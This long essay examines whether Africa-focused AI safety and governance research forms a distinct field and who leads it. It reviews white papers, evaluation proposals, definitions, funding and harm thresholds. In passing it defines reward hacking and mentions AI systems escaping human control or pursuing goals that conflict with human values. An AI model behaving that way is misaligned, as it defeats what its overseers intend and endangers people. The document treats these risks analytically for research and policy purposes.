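# AI safety and governance research focused on Africa: whether it is a distinct field and who leads it

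## What makes a research field distinct, and what counts as African AI safety research

AI safety and governance research focused on Africa studies the harm that AI systems could do in African countries and the laws, tests and institutions that might prevent it. The literature is small and recent. In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) proposed a research and policy programme for the whole continent. Six months later, in *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026) asked whether tests designed in Western settings would catch the dangers that the most capable AI systems pose in African ones. Use of AI is still low across much of the continent, probably under 10% according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), but it is rising.

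It is unclear whether AI safety and governance research focused on Africa is a field of its own or a regional branch of an older one. The older field could be AI safety, whose tests come mostly from Western countries, or the earlier African work on AI ethics. A second question is who leads the research, meaning who chooses the problems, controls the money and speaks for it in public. The answers have practical effects. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *What Is AI Safety?* that a field's boundaries shape what its researchers read, whom they work with and which of them politicians treat as experts.

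### The vocabulary

AI safety is research and practice aimed at preventing harm from AI systems. A filter that blocks a chatbot user's request for help with a weapon is a small example. People disagree about how wide a range of harms the term covers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI belongs to the field, including work on bias, privacy and misinformation. They accept that many people in AI safety use the label more narrowly, for work on catastrophes that future systems might cause or for a branch of safety engineering.

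The boundary of AI safety also changes over time. The *International AI Safety Report* is an expert assessment that governments commissioned at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Its 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, but the 2026 edition leaves these out and covers only risks that arise with the most advanced AI capabilities. A study of chatbots and privacy in Kenya would therefore have been within the report's scope in 2025 but not in 2026.

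Responsible AI is the older body of work on fairness, rights, accountability and inclusion, and African researchers were doing it before the phrase "AI safety" was common in Africa. One example is the Global Index on Responsible AI. Segun and colleagues report that it found most countries lack mechanisms to protect human rights at risk from AI.

AI governance means the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that steer how AI is built and used. The African Union's Continental AI Strategy is one example. Governance research studies such instruments. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), for instance, reviews African governments' policy frameworks and public statements and rates how much weight each country gives to development and to safety.

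Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-5 was a frontier model when it came out in 2025, but newer models have since overtaken it. A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI system can or does behave in ways that lead to harm. For example, testers might ask a model in many ways how to make a dangerous chemical and record how often it complies. Ireri and colleagues separate tests of what a model can do from tests of what it tends to do by default, since a model may have a dangerous ability that it seldom uses.

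An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI and advises government. Britain's institute, now called the AI Security Institute, studies cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems. In August 2025, Segun and colleagues listed institutes in the US, the UK, the EU, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada, but none in Africa.

### How fields form

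Harding and Kirk-Giannini count any "recognizably cohesive community of researchers" working on a subject as a field. This definition is broad, and the main difficulty is deciding what makes a community recognizably cohesive. Sociologists of science have tried to identify those features.

*The Social and Epistemic Organization of Scientific Work* (Hackett, Parker and colleagues, 2017) describes how a research field typically forms. Researchers in several places take up similar problems without knowing of one another, then discover their common interest through papers published in scattered journals. As they make more contact, they form small, close groups with looser networks around them. Through debate, they reach some agreement on problems, definitions, techniques and findings, and develop shared standards for judging work. Associations, conferences and journals come later, and the field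 rarely becomes a new discipline.

Funding can disturb this order, because a funder can pay for a centre before its members agree on what they are studying. Hackett and colleagues describe "grand challenge" campaigns, in which governments and foundations direct scientists towards goals chosen in advance. A funded centre is therefore not enough to show that a field exists.

A specialty is a smaller group within a field. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn described it as up to several hundred people competing for intellectual command of one area. Members of a specialty share a problem and a literature but take their general standards from the parent field. For example, the sociologists who studied the birth of scientific specialties in the 1960s and 1970s formed a specialty within the social study of science.

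A regional agenda is looser still. It applies the questions and methods of an existing field to a particular place, and it can be large, useful and well funded without being a field itself. The Beninese philosopher Hountondji (2008), in *Knowledge of Africa, Knowledge by Africans*, observes that African Studies relies on theories and methods that history, sociology and linguistics had developed long before anyone applied them to Africa.

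An intellectual movement differs from all of these because it is defined by the opposition it faces. *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (Frickel and Gross, 2005), the standard account, defines such movements as collective efforts to pursue a research programme against resistance from other scientists, as recorded in Concept Cartography's entry *scientific/intellectual movement (sim)*. *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser, 2014), an interview with Frickel, summarises the rest of the account. A movement has a more or less coherent programme whose core practices break with what the surrounding discipline expects. It is political, because success would redistribute attention, power and resources. It is also organised and lasts for a limited time.

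Frickel and Gross add four propositions about when movements arise and succeed:

- High-status scholars have a complaint against the main tendencies of the day.
- The movement can get hold of money, jobs and prestige.
- It has places where members can meet possible recruits over a sustained period.
- Members frame their ideas in ways that matter to people already in the field.

Frickel's own gloss in the interview is that good ideas are necessary but do not win without champions who build alliances.

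Some fields, such as gender studies, disability studies and indigenous studies, grew out of movements. Koskinen and Rolin (2019), in *Scientific/Intellectual Movements Remedying Epistemic Injustice*, use indigenous studies to argue that a movement can repair unfairness in whose knowledge science takes seriously, because that unfairness often needs structural remedies as well as better behaviour by individuals. Segun and colleagues describe this kind of unfairness when they complain that global debates on AI safety have not meaningfully integrated African perspectives. But neglect is different from resistance, and the Frickel and Gross definition fits a research programme badly if nobody opposes it and institutions in the parent field help to pay for it.

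### Six tests

The sociology points to six things to look for. All of them come in degrees.

| Test | What would pass | What would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Its own questions | Researchers ask something that neither AI safety nor responsible AI was asking, and others take it up | A familiar question with "in Africa" added |
| Its own risks | A route to serious harm that depends on conditions common in African countries and rare elsewhere | A general risk that is merely larger in Africa |
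| Its own methods | A technique that African conditions made necessary and that works when tried | Standard techniques, translated or scaled down |
| Its own findings | Measured results that work done elsewhere did not predict | Arguments that such results probably exist |
| Its own institutions and money | Centres and posts that outlast a grant and control their own agenda | Short projects on topics chosen by outside funders |
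| A community that builds on its own work | Separate groups reuse, correct and dispute one another's results | Authors who answer only to colleagues abroad, or mainly cite themselves |

AI safety is an example of a field that passes the first test. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace its technical agenda to the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned philosophical worries about superintelligence into five research problems that other people could work on. One was reward hacking, where a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. African work has to pass the test against both AI safety and responsible AI, because a question that is new to AI safety may be an old one in responsible AI.

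The test on risks should include checking whether the argument still holds when another region is substituted for Africa. Ireri and colleagues write that the problem they describe is likely to extend to any region whose conditions are not adequately reflected in the design of evaluations. An argument that works equally well for Bolivia or Nepal may be sound and important, but it supports a field of context-sensitive safety testing more than an African one.

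The test on findings depends on what Ireri and colleagues call the portability gap, the chance that a safety result obtained in one setting does not hold in another. Researchers can argue that such a gap could exist, but to show that it does, they must run the same test in both settings. One surprising result in one language would be evidence only about that language and that model, and a field needs to accumulate such results.

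The test for institutions should not require university departments and journals, since AI safety grew up largely without them. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk (human extinction or a comparable disaster) built their own intellectual world outside academia. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* identifies four ways they did this: online community-building through forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. African researchers could also meet the test with forums and fellowships, as long as these endure and the people running them decide what to study.

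Of these tests, others have come closest to measuring the community test. Roytburg and Miller took 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, labelled each author by the keywords in their papers, and counted who wrote with whom. Of the ties between authors, 83.1% joined two people in the same camp. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers alone. Both are lower than the total because a tie between the camps counts once in the total but counts against each camp separately. The separation shrank when they shuffled the labels at random or rewired the ties, so it was not explained by how many papers people write.

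Roytburg and Miller's analysis would be hard to repeat for African safety work. They left out preprints, and for the author network they also dropped everyone with a single paper, which removed nearly four in five authors. The same rules would probably exclude much of the African literature, which is young and includes work such as Segun and colleagues' text, which they call a white paper.

Shared authors and citations give a rougher measure. Three of the Ireri paper's nine authors (Abungu, Stephanie Kasaon and Jonathan Shock) also co-wrote the Segun paper, which cites earlier work by two of its own co-authors, Abungu and Joanna Wiaterek. This is good evidence of a network but weak evidence of debate, because nobody in the network is yet checking the results of researchers they don't know. Hountondji sets a more demanding standard. He complains that African scholars have too often held "vertical"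 discussions with counterparts in the North, and he wants "horizontal" discussions in which they answer each other. He calls research aimed at the needs of Northern readers "extraverted".

A field needs to pass most of the six tests, and the last is nearly essential. Research that had local risks and findings but borrowed everything else would be a productive regional agenda. An active community working on a shared problem with the parent field's methods would be a specialty. An effort with organisation, money and a grievance but few results so far would look most like a movement, provided that somebody was resisting it.

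### Whose work counts

Applying any of the tests requires first deciding which research is African. That could mean research about Africa, research by people working in Africa, research by Africans anywhere, or research paid for in Africa.

Hountondji explains the difference between the first rule and the others with a point of Latin grammar. *Historia Africae*, the history of Africa, can mean a history about Africa or a history that Africa produces. Most people who speak of African history or African linguistics mean the former, but Hountondji defined African philosophy as philosophy done by Africans. His definition includes an African scholar's reading of Kant and excludes a Belgian missionary's book on Bantu thought. He adds that this does not make the African works better. The choice remains contested in African studies. *What is African in Africa(n) Studies?* (2014) notes that Western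 scholars still dominate that field and links the power to define it to the question of who owns its knowledge.

The case of Cecil Abungu, one of the Ireri paper's two corresponding authors, shows how much the rule matters. The Institute for Law & AI's profile *Cecil Abungu* describes Abungu as a PhD student at the University of Cambridge who has a first law degree from Nairobi and coordinates the ILINA Program. Abungu says in the first-person profile *Cecil Abungu* that ILINA focuses on AI safety in the Global South and Africa.

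Under the first rule, the Ireri and Segun papers both count, wherever their authors live. Abungu's research on legal liability for highly capable AI would count only if it dealt with African law or African cases.

The rule about working in Africa does not clearly include or exclude Cecil Abungu. A Cambridge doctorate suggests exclusion, but the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's profile *Cecil Abungu* also lists a lectureship at Strathmore Law School in Nairobi. Using the affiliations printed on papers does not help much. Segun and colleagues list Abungu under Cambridge alone, while Ireri and colleagues list both ILINA and Cambridge, so Abungu's classification would change from one paper to the next.

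If the criterion is where researchers come from, Abungu's work counts again. Segun and colleagues describe themselves as researchers and practitioners "from Africa", although four of the 25 give addresses at Oxford, Cambridge or Luxembourg. They do not say whether "from" refers to birth, citizenship, training or work.

The rule about money produces yet another list. The funders named on the first page of the Ireri paper are Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office and Canada's International Development Research Centre, which supported the contribution of Shock, a mathematician at the University of Cape Town. Shock's contribution therefore meets the residence rule but not the rule about money.

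Who leads this research therefore depends on how it is defined. Abungu is one of the people leading it if it is defined by subject, but is not part of it if it is defined strictly by residence.

Selecting research by its subject is the most sensible way to judge whether there is a field, because most of the tests concern what the work contains. Recording researchers' residence, origin and funding separately is a better way to judge who leads it, because a single count would hide cases where Africans do the research but someone elsewhere decides what they study.

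## What the African agenda papers mean by AI safety

To pass the first test, African researchers must be asking something that researchers in AI safety and responsible AI were not already asking. Their questions are hard to identify because African authors use "AI safety" for quite different things: deepfakes in elections, lost call-centre jobs, discarded computers, automated welfare systems with no appeal process, and AI that escapes human control.

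### Two definitions in one white paper

Segun and colleagues give the fullest statement, defining AI safety twice in the introduction to their white paper. They first call it a scientific field that deals with the risks and harms of frontier AI models, including ethical, economic and environmental harms as well as existential ones. For their own purposes, they then define it as a "socio-technical discourse" about the significant threats that AI systems pose to the security of people and the environment. A socio-technical approach treats a technology and the people and institutions around it as a single system. The second definition is not limited to frontier models, so it covers systems that the first leaves out, such as a ten-year-old credit-scoring program.

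Segun and colleagues need the wider definition because most of their examples involve ordinary AI. Face-recognition cameras, content-moderation software and customer-service chatbots can all do harm, even when they are far less advanced than frontier models. But the paper never argues for widening the definition, so a reader who accepts that frontier models need special scrutiny gets no reason to extend it to a camera system.

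One of their footnotes also defines AI safety as the prevention of unintended harm and treats malicious interference with AI systems as a separate subject, AI security. Taken literally, this definition would exclude voice-cloning scams, since the scammer intends harm. Yet scams appear in the first part of their list of risks.

### Borrowed headings and African cases

The list follows three headings from the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which Segun and colleagues call the field's gold standard. The headings are malicious use (deliberate harm), malfunction (harm from technical failure) and systemic risk (harm from the spread of AI through society). The 2026 edition keeps them, so it is easy to compare what each group of authors puts under them.

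| Heading | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Segun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | AI-generated content and crime; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks | Threats to democracy and rights; manipulation of opinion; foreign influence; military use; cybercrime; violence against women and girls |
| Malfunction | Reliability; loss of control | Reliability; bias and fairness |
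| Systemic risk | Labour markets; human autonomy | Labour; the environment |

On malicious use, Segun and colleagues write mostly about governments and fraudsters. In Bulawayo, Zimbabwe, activists fear that the authorities will use face-recognition cameras for surveillance. Ugandan police say such cameras helped them track down and arrest more than 836 suspects, but activists there point to the government's poor record on human rights. In Ghana, cybercriminals known as "sakawa" use deepfakes to impersonate relatives in mobile-money scams. OpenAI reported banning the accounts of a self-described youth organisation that had used ChatGPT to write comments meant to influence Ghana's presidential election.

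The malfunctions are failures of reliability and fairness. Power cuts can take a diagnostic tool offline when a clinic needs it. Maternal-health systems in southern Africa may learn from data that leave out local practices. According to Segun and colleagues, Meta's moderation software wrongly flagged posts in the Middle East and North Africa 77% of the time in 2020. During the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region, the software failed to flag hate speech and violent content.

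The papers' examples of systemic risk concern jobs and electronic waste. Kenya, Ghana and other English-speaking countries have courted foreign companies that outsource customer service and office work, a business worth about $200 million to Ghana's economy. Companies that automate this work no longer need to send it abroad. The Agbogbloshie dump in Accra takes in an estimated 15,000 tons of electronic waste, and only 11 African countries have a national law or policy on such waste.

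AI's role in these harms varies widely. Segun and colleagues do not estimate how much of the waste in Accra comes from AI hardware. They describe how rumours led people in the Democratic Republic of Congo to attack health workers during Ebola outbreaks between 2018 and 2020, but offer no evidence that AI spread the rumours. The alleged Chinese theft of camera footage from the African Union's headquarters is more about who controls infrastructure than about AI.

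Segun and colleagues' list omits two dangers that feature prominently in mainstream safety work. One is biological and chemical weapons, and the other is loss of control, which the international report describes as a malfunction in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control. Segun and colleagues do use "loss of control" in a subheading, but there they discuss armed groups that might seize AI-enabled weapons.

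Segun and colleagues' main Kenyan example is not supported by the only source they cite for it. They write that AI-altered audio clips and social media bots spread false narratives during Kenya's 2022 elections and made ethnic tensions worse. The source, the BBC's *Kenya elections 2022* (2022), is a fact-check from the month before the vote. Most of it concerns whether the two leading presidential candidates, Raila Odinga and William Ruto, had the university qualifications they claimed. It also describes a video of an Odinga rally to which somebody had added the sound of a crowd chanting Ruto's name.

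The audio was fake, but the BBC does not mention AI, bots or ethnic tension, and anyone with ordinary editing software could have made the clip. Agbele's *Disinformation and misinformation during Kenya's 2022 election* describes networks of fake accounts, artificial hashtags, and well-paid influencers and bloggers. That makes the claim about bots more plausible, though the evidence points at least partly to people paid to post. The original claim could still be true, but its footnote shows only that the soundtrack was edited. This is an awkward gap in a paper whose abstract puts deepfakes in elections first among Africa's distinctive risks.

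### The argument from sovereignty

Segun and colleagues acknowledge that some AI risks fall on poorer countries everywhere, but they argue for treating Africa separately because of its history. African countries share the experience of colonial rule, of building states after it, and of being caught between rival powers today. Outsiders have repeatedly undermined their sovereignty, and foreign companies are now building much of the infrastructure that AI needs. Huawei plans to invest $430 million in African data centres, and Microsoft and its partner G42 have announced a $1 billion programme in Kenya. Africa has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers. Segun and colleagues consider this dependence a safety risk in itself, because a country that relies on foreign systems has little say in how those systems affect its people.

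Sovereignty protects states, but several of the white paper's cases are about people who need protection from the state. A Ugandan government that owned its cameras, data centres and models could watch its opponents more easily than one that had to rent them from Huawei. Segun and colleagues partly address this by putting human rights at the top of their action plan, but they do not say which should prevail when a government's control over technology conflicts with its citizens' rights.

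The argument is also weak on the substitution test, since a similar argument about empire and foreign technology could be made for Caribbean and South-East Asian countries. Those regions lack the African Union, a continental body that can coordinate policy and bargain for its members. Its existence is a good reason to organise the work by continent, but it does not give researchers a new question.

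African groups have too little computing power to run large automated tests on frontier models, as Segun and colleagues note, so they have to rely on results from elsewhere. In this sense, sovereignty is partly about who can check the evidence that a system is safe.

### The five-point plan

The white paper ends with five proposals:

1. A policy approach that starts from the human rights of the people most exposed to AI's social and economic harms.
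2. An African AI safety institute.
3. Public education about AI, from free online courses to lessons in schools.
4. An early-warning system for AI-driven threats, with benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems) in more than 25 African languages.
5. An annual African Union forum on AI safety and security, with an initial mandate of at least ten years.

The early-warning system is the most original of these. Language models would search social media, messaging and radio for inflammatory stories in languages such as Kiswahili and Oromo, and image-analysis software would look for deepfakes. Journalists, community peacebuilders and the authorities would receive the alerts. Building the system would require new methods for languages that safety researchers have largely ignored.

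The system would also monitor what people say. Segun and colleagues write that many African leaders have a poor record of tolerating opposition, yet they do not say who would run the system or what would stop a government from using it against its critics. The plan covers the harms that made the wide definition necessary in less detail. It includes no proposal on electronic waste, and it addresses lost jobs only through the general commitment to human rights.

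### Catastrophic risk in the Global South

Another line of work starts with the most advanced systems. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) were concerned that growth in data and computing power would produce AI whose goals conflict with human values. They considered what part countries of the Global South could play in governing global catastrophic risks.

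A year later, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) made the case at length in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. They use "highly capable AI" to mean systems that do economically valuable work at or above human level. They expected such systems within five to ten years.

The argument has four premises:

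- Companies will probably build highly capable AI by continuing to scale up data and computing power.
- Many countries in the Global South share weaknesses that will last for decades, including weak institutions, recurring armed conflict and economies that depend on cheap labour.
- Highly capable AI would make those weaknesses more dangerous.
- National regulation cannot keep the harm out, because people can reach foreign software over the internet and the data centres that run it may be in other countries.

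Abungu and colleagues conclude that governments in the Global South must influence highly capable AI while companies are still developing it.

Their discussion of war illustrates the third premise. Africa had more than 50 conflicts between non-state groups in 2017 alone. Autonomous weapons would let small groups carry out large attacks without risking many of their own fighters. Abungu and colleagues consider the objection that such groups lack the expertise and computing power to use these weapons. They answer that foreign states are already accused of supplying drones and weapons to the warring sides in Sudan, that smugglers move commercial drones, and that prices will fall.

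The argument about manipulation is weaker. Abungu and colleagues cite surveys in which people in countries such as Brazil, India and South Africa trusted AI more than people in richer countries did. They add that adult literacy in sub-Saharan Africa was 66% in 2020, compared with 89% worldwide, and that less educated people are more likely to believe scientific misinformation. This evidence doesn't measure whether an AI system would manipulate a Kenyan more easily than a Canadian, which researchers could test.

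Economic decline, worse wars, lasting authoritarian rule, manipulation and the subordination of local cultures depend on conditions in the countries concerned. The last risk in the paper, mass death caused by AI with the wrong goals, does not, because a system able to kill everyone would be as dangerous in Toronto as in Nairobi. For this risk, Abungu and colleagues rely on the standard literature on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They add that it would be particularly unfair for people in the Global South to die because of a technology that richer countries built mainly for their own benefit.

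The hardest objection to the paper concerns its recommendations to governments. Abungu and colleagues recommend expert study groups on highly capable AI and coalitions to put pressure on AI companies and Western governments. But they also say that these countries have limited bargaining power and that older problems already take up much of their attention and money. They do not show that a coalition of such countries could change what a company in California builds. A finance minister could agree that every risk in the paper is real and still decide to spend the money on courts and schools, which would also make the country less vulnerable to AI.

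Their question also covers more than 130 countries, not only African ones, and many of its examples come from Latin America, Asia and the Middle East.

The training course of the ILINA Program, which Abungu coordinates, is closer to mainstream AI safety. Abungu's syllabus, *ILINA 4.0. Seminar Schedule & Syllabus*, opens by stating that AI could pose catastrophic risks to human safety. Nine of the twelve weeks cover AI and its governance, and the other three teach research skills. Participants must read a technical paper on alignment, a British government paper on frontier risks and a list of ten arguments that AI threatens human survival, though they also discuss whether people overstate the danger.

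Abungu tells participants that the course has no specific jurisdictional focus but refers most often to the US and the EU. The legal readings include articles of the EU's AI Act and North American lawsuits, but no African statute or case, and the paper on the Global South is optional. The course prepares participants to join the existing field. It teaches the established literature, as an introductory course naturally would, and graduates who want jobs in AI safety will need to know it.

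### Risks of the model and risks of its surroundings

Orembo, who works at the think tank Research ICT Africa, wrote *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026) after the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. Orembo wants to change that agenda, and distinguishes model risks, which come from what an AI system can do, from deployment risks, which come from how the system interacts with the institutions that use it and the people it affects. Deception and help with biological weapons are model risks. Deployment risks include a credit-scoring system that shuts informal workers out of finance and an automated welfare system that offers no appeal.

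Orembo accepts that model risks deserve serious attention, but criticizes government safety institutes for testing for little else. As a result, Orembo argues, a model can pass every frontier evaluation and still cause harm in a country with different institutions.

One premise is that safety rules assume what Orembo calls a safe background: working courts, data protection authorities with real powers, reliable electricity, formal jobs that generate records, and a press that can expose failures. A transparency report, for example, protects nobody by itself, but it helps if journalists read it, a regulator can investigate and a court can order a remedy. If a country copies the reporting rule without those institutions, the rule may do nothing or cause new harms.

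An obvious objection is that a country without working courts needs courts, which AI safety researchers have no special skill in building. Orembo proposes a regional body that would test imported systems in African languages and settings, with help from civil society groups, which often see harm before it reaches official records. Such testing would address some of the examples better than others. Orembo cites a UN scientific panel's finding that machine translation had rendered "antibiotics" as "insecticides". A tester in any laboratory could catch that error by including the right language, so it is a failure of the model as much as of its surroundings. But testing a model would not reveal that a welfare claimant has nowhere to appeal.

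Orembo also notes that Africa's 54 countries differ enormously in institutional capacity. Countries therefore have the safe background to different degrees, and some outside Africa have less of it than some inside. Orembo does not compare the same AI system, under the same rules, in countries with strong and weak institutions, and the premise would be much stronger with such a comparison.

### How far this differs from mainstream AI safety

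Whether these papers count as AI safety research depends on how the term is defined. Most of the white paper's cases fall outside the narrow definition, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini call the "Catastrophic Conception". Abungu and colleagues' paper fits that definition and differs from the usual literature mainly in its focus on who would suffer most.

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) use published safety research to argue for a broader view of AI safety. They searched two academic databases in November 2023, added papers by following citations from 11 influential works, and narrowed 2,783 candidates to 383 papers. They sorted the risks in those papers into eight types. The largest group dealt with systems that fail on noisy or unusual data, and only a few papers directly discussed existential risk. They conclude that AI safety grew out of ordinary engineering safety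 and should make room for many motives and methods.

Segun and colleagues cite this review, but it makes their agenda look less new. One of the eight types covers distributional shift, the difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. An engineer would use that term for a model that learned from American and European data and then fails in Ghana. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also found work on whether a system is safe in the broader context of its deployment, which is a more general version of Orembo's subject.

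Even so, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's broad conception of AI safety is mostly technical. The eight types do not include lost jobs, electronic waste or foreign ownership of data centres. They also excluded papers whose contribution applied only to one narrow use of AI. That rule would probably have excluded a study of a single hospital's diagnostic tool in Kumasi, however serious the harm it found.

The international report dropped bias and the environment only after Segun and colleagues had borrowed its headings. That change widened the gap between the white paper and the mainstream. The wider gap is a weak basis for a separate field, because a future edition of the report could close it again.

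African specialists also have some part in this process. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, credits Scott Singer and Jane Munga on its page for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and lists its Africa Program there. Segun and colleagues cite Munga's earlier work on Africa's role in AI governance.

### How far it differs from responsible AI

The more harms Segun and colleagues include in their definition of AI safety, the harder it is to tell their agenda from responsible AI. To measure what African governments do about safety, they use the 2024 Global Index on Responsible AI, which covers 138 countries and treats "Safety, Accuracy and Reliability" as one of 19 areas of responsible AI. The 2025 white paper instead treats fairness and human rights as parts of safety, although five of the index's seven authors also wrote it.

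The argument about colonialism is also older. In *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020), the Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane argued that countries in the Global South import technology built around Western values and interests with little scrutiny. Birhane compared the power of Western technology companies to colonial power, but driven by corporate agendas rather than governments. Segun and colleagues make the same argument about digital colonialism.

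The institutions overlap too. Canada's International Development Research Centre helped found the AI4D programme, which was funding African research on responsible AI before the white paper appeared. One of the white paper's authors works at the centre.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), written with Serena Oduro, measured how far apart the two older fields, AI safety and AI ethics, are on race. It covered 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as safety, ethics, reliability or other. A second pass recorded the methods and evidence in the safety and ethics papers and whether their abstracts mentioned race. Another model repeated both steps on samples, and one author decided every case where the two models' results differed.

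Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025 and overtook ethics papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 8 mentioned race and none named Black or African-diaspora communities. Silva interprets this through the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argues that modern Western thought treats the white middle-class man as if he stood for all humanity. On this reading, the same habit determines whose suffering counts as a catastrophe and whose counts as bias.

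Part of the result follows from Silva's deliberately narrow definition of safety, which was taken from AI companies' own frameworks and research agendas and put most work on social bias in language models under ethics. But Silva also checked the wording of the abstracts separately from the sorting, and only 3 of 254 papers that focused on race described the racial harm in safety terms. The rest of the result may reflect a division of labour between two fields rather than indifference, though Silva replies that the division matters because safety frameworks increasingly determine which tests developers build.

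The study is only indirect evidence about Africa, because a paper on medical advice in Hausa might never mention race, and Silva left out preprints, journals and workshops, where much of the African work appears. Its other figures are more useful for judging Orembo's complaint. About 94% of the safety papers relied on automated metrics. Only 0.8% of the safety papers and 4.8% of the ethics papers drew on evidence from deployed systems, and only 42 of the 4,226 ethics papers focused mainly on the Global South or decolonial perspectives. Both older fields have left plenty of room for African research, though the questions they neglected aren't necessarily new.

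The portability gap for frontier models has the best claim to be a new question, especially where the gap comes from infrastructure and institutions rather than language. Responsible AI researchers had long studied technology in its social setting, but governments began setting up institutes to test frontier models only after the Bletchley summit in 2023. Safety researchers had studied changes in data, but that work does not cover the absence of a regulator. Ireri and colleagues asked the question about the gravest harms early in 2026. Orembo's essay asked it about everyday harms in July without mentioning or building on their paper, so more than one group has raised the question.

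## Whether African conditions create severe risks of their own

A risk passes the second test if the way it harms people depends on conditions that are common in African countries and rare elsewhere. Ireri and colleagues have made the most systematic attempt to find such risks. They define what would count as a severe risk from frontier AI in an African country and describe how one could arise. They also conclude that misalignment, where an AI system fails to do what people intend, has no specifically African form.

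### The portability gap

Every safety evaluation takes place under particular conditions, including the language of the prompts, the equipment and the people who act on the model's answers. A change in any of these can create a portability gap. Ireri and colleagues accept that no evaluation will be complete, because testers can cover only a tiny share of the possible combinations of model, user and setting. But they object that the combinations tested include too few African settings.

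Health care is their main example. In January 2026, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million initiative to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary-care clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. Only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity. The region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, while the World Health Organization's threshold for universal health coverage is 4.45. An AI tool might look safe in a trial because experienced doctors catch its mistakes, then do harm in a clinic where a nurse has nobody to consult.

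Missing data make the gap wider. Africa has more than 160 public health emergencies a year but supplies only about 1% of the world's health data. Ireri and colleagues argue that although African doctors also learn from research done elsewhere, they adapt to the diseases they see around them, whereas an AI system may not do so without deliberate training and testing. That is plausible, but a clinic can also give a language model the national treatment guidelines to work from. Researchers would have to measure how much of the gap remains.

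Ireri and colleagues also distinguish between inherent and external criticality in infrastructure. A hospital or a water system is inherently critical because its failure hurts people directly, and it is externally critical if its failure also brings down other systems. They argue that many African systems are critical in both ways and already under strain, so an AI error could spread from one to the next.

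They have good evidence of strain but weaker evidence of interdependence, which comes from research on how failures spread through cities in general. That research does not show that African systems are more tightly connected than others, and some may be less so. For example, a clinic with its own generator and paper records is badly equipped, but it can keep working when the grid and the software fail.

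Ireri and colleagues accept that the problem extends to other regions, but they focus on Africa because governments there are promoting AI and companies are already deploying it. This is a sensible reason to start testing in Africa, but it does not show that the risks are specific to Africa. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* also accepts that other regions put adoption ahead of governance, but argues that Africa's combination of structural vulnerability, weak regulatory capacity and limited representation in global forums makes the consequences worse. That combination could be distinctive even if none of its parts is, but showing this would require comparing African countries with places such as Haiti, Nepal and Papua New Guinea, which neither paper does.

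The idea of a portability gap also comes from earlier work on responsible AI. In the body of their paper, Ireri and colleagues call the problem the "portability trap", a term from a 2019 paper on fairness in machine learning by Andrew Selbst and colleagues. Applying it to frontier models and mass casualties is new.

### How much harm counts as severe

Ireri and colleagues define critical harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic loss and damage equal to 5% of a country's annual GDP. They count a risk of critical harm from a frontier system as a severe AI risk only if it also meets further conditions on how the harm comes about.

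They based the casualty figure partly on recent disasters in Africa:

- Attackers killed hundreds of civilians in Axum, Ethiopia, in about 24 hours in November 2020.
- Boko Haram fighters killed between 150 and 2,000 people in the Nigerian town of Baga within five days.
- Côte d'Ivoire's post-election crisis of 2010 led to at least 3,000 deaths over five months.
- Burundi's political crisis of 2015 led to between 700 and 1,000 deaths within a year.

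Ireri and colleagues conclude that how quickly people die matters as well as how many. They propose that either thousands of casualties over months or hundreds within weeks should qualify. But the final definition they recommend to evaluators includes only the threshold of thousands. If only deaths are counted, this definition clearly covers the crisis in Côte d'Ivoire, but it covers Baga only if the highest estimates are right, and it leaves out Axum, where the killing was concentrated in a very short time. Evaluators who adopt the definition will therefore use a stricter standard than the reasoning behind it supports.

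### Thresholds used by companies and legislatures

Ireri and colleagues compare their threshold with those of two AI companies and two American states. Some of these have changed since.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI treats a danger as relevant only if it is also plausible, measurable, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI was still applying the framework in September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* announced that a model had reached the framework's critical level for cybersecurity. About two weeks earlier, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) had reported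 that OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework.

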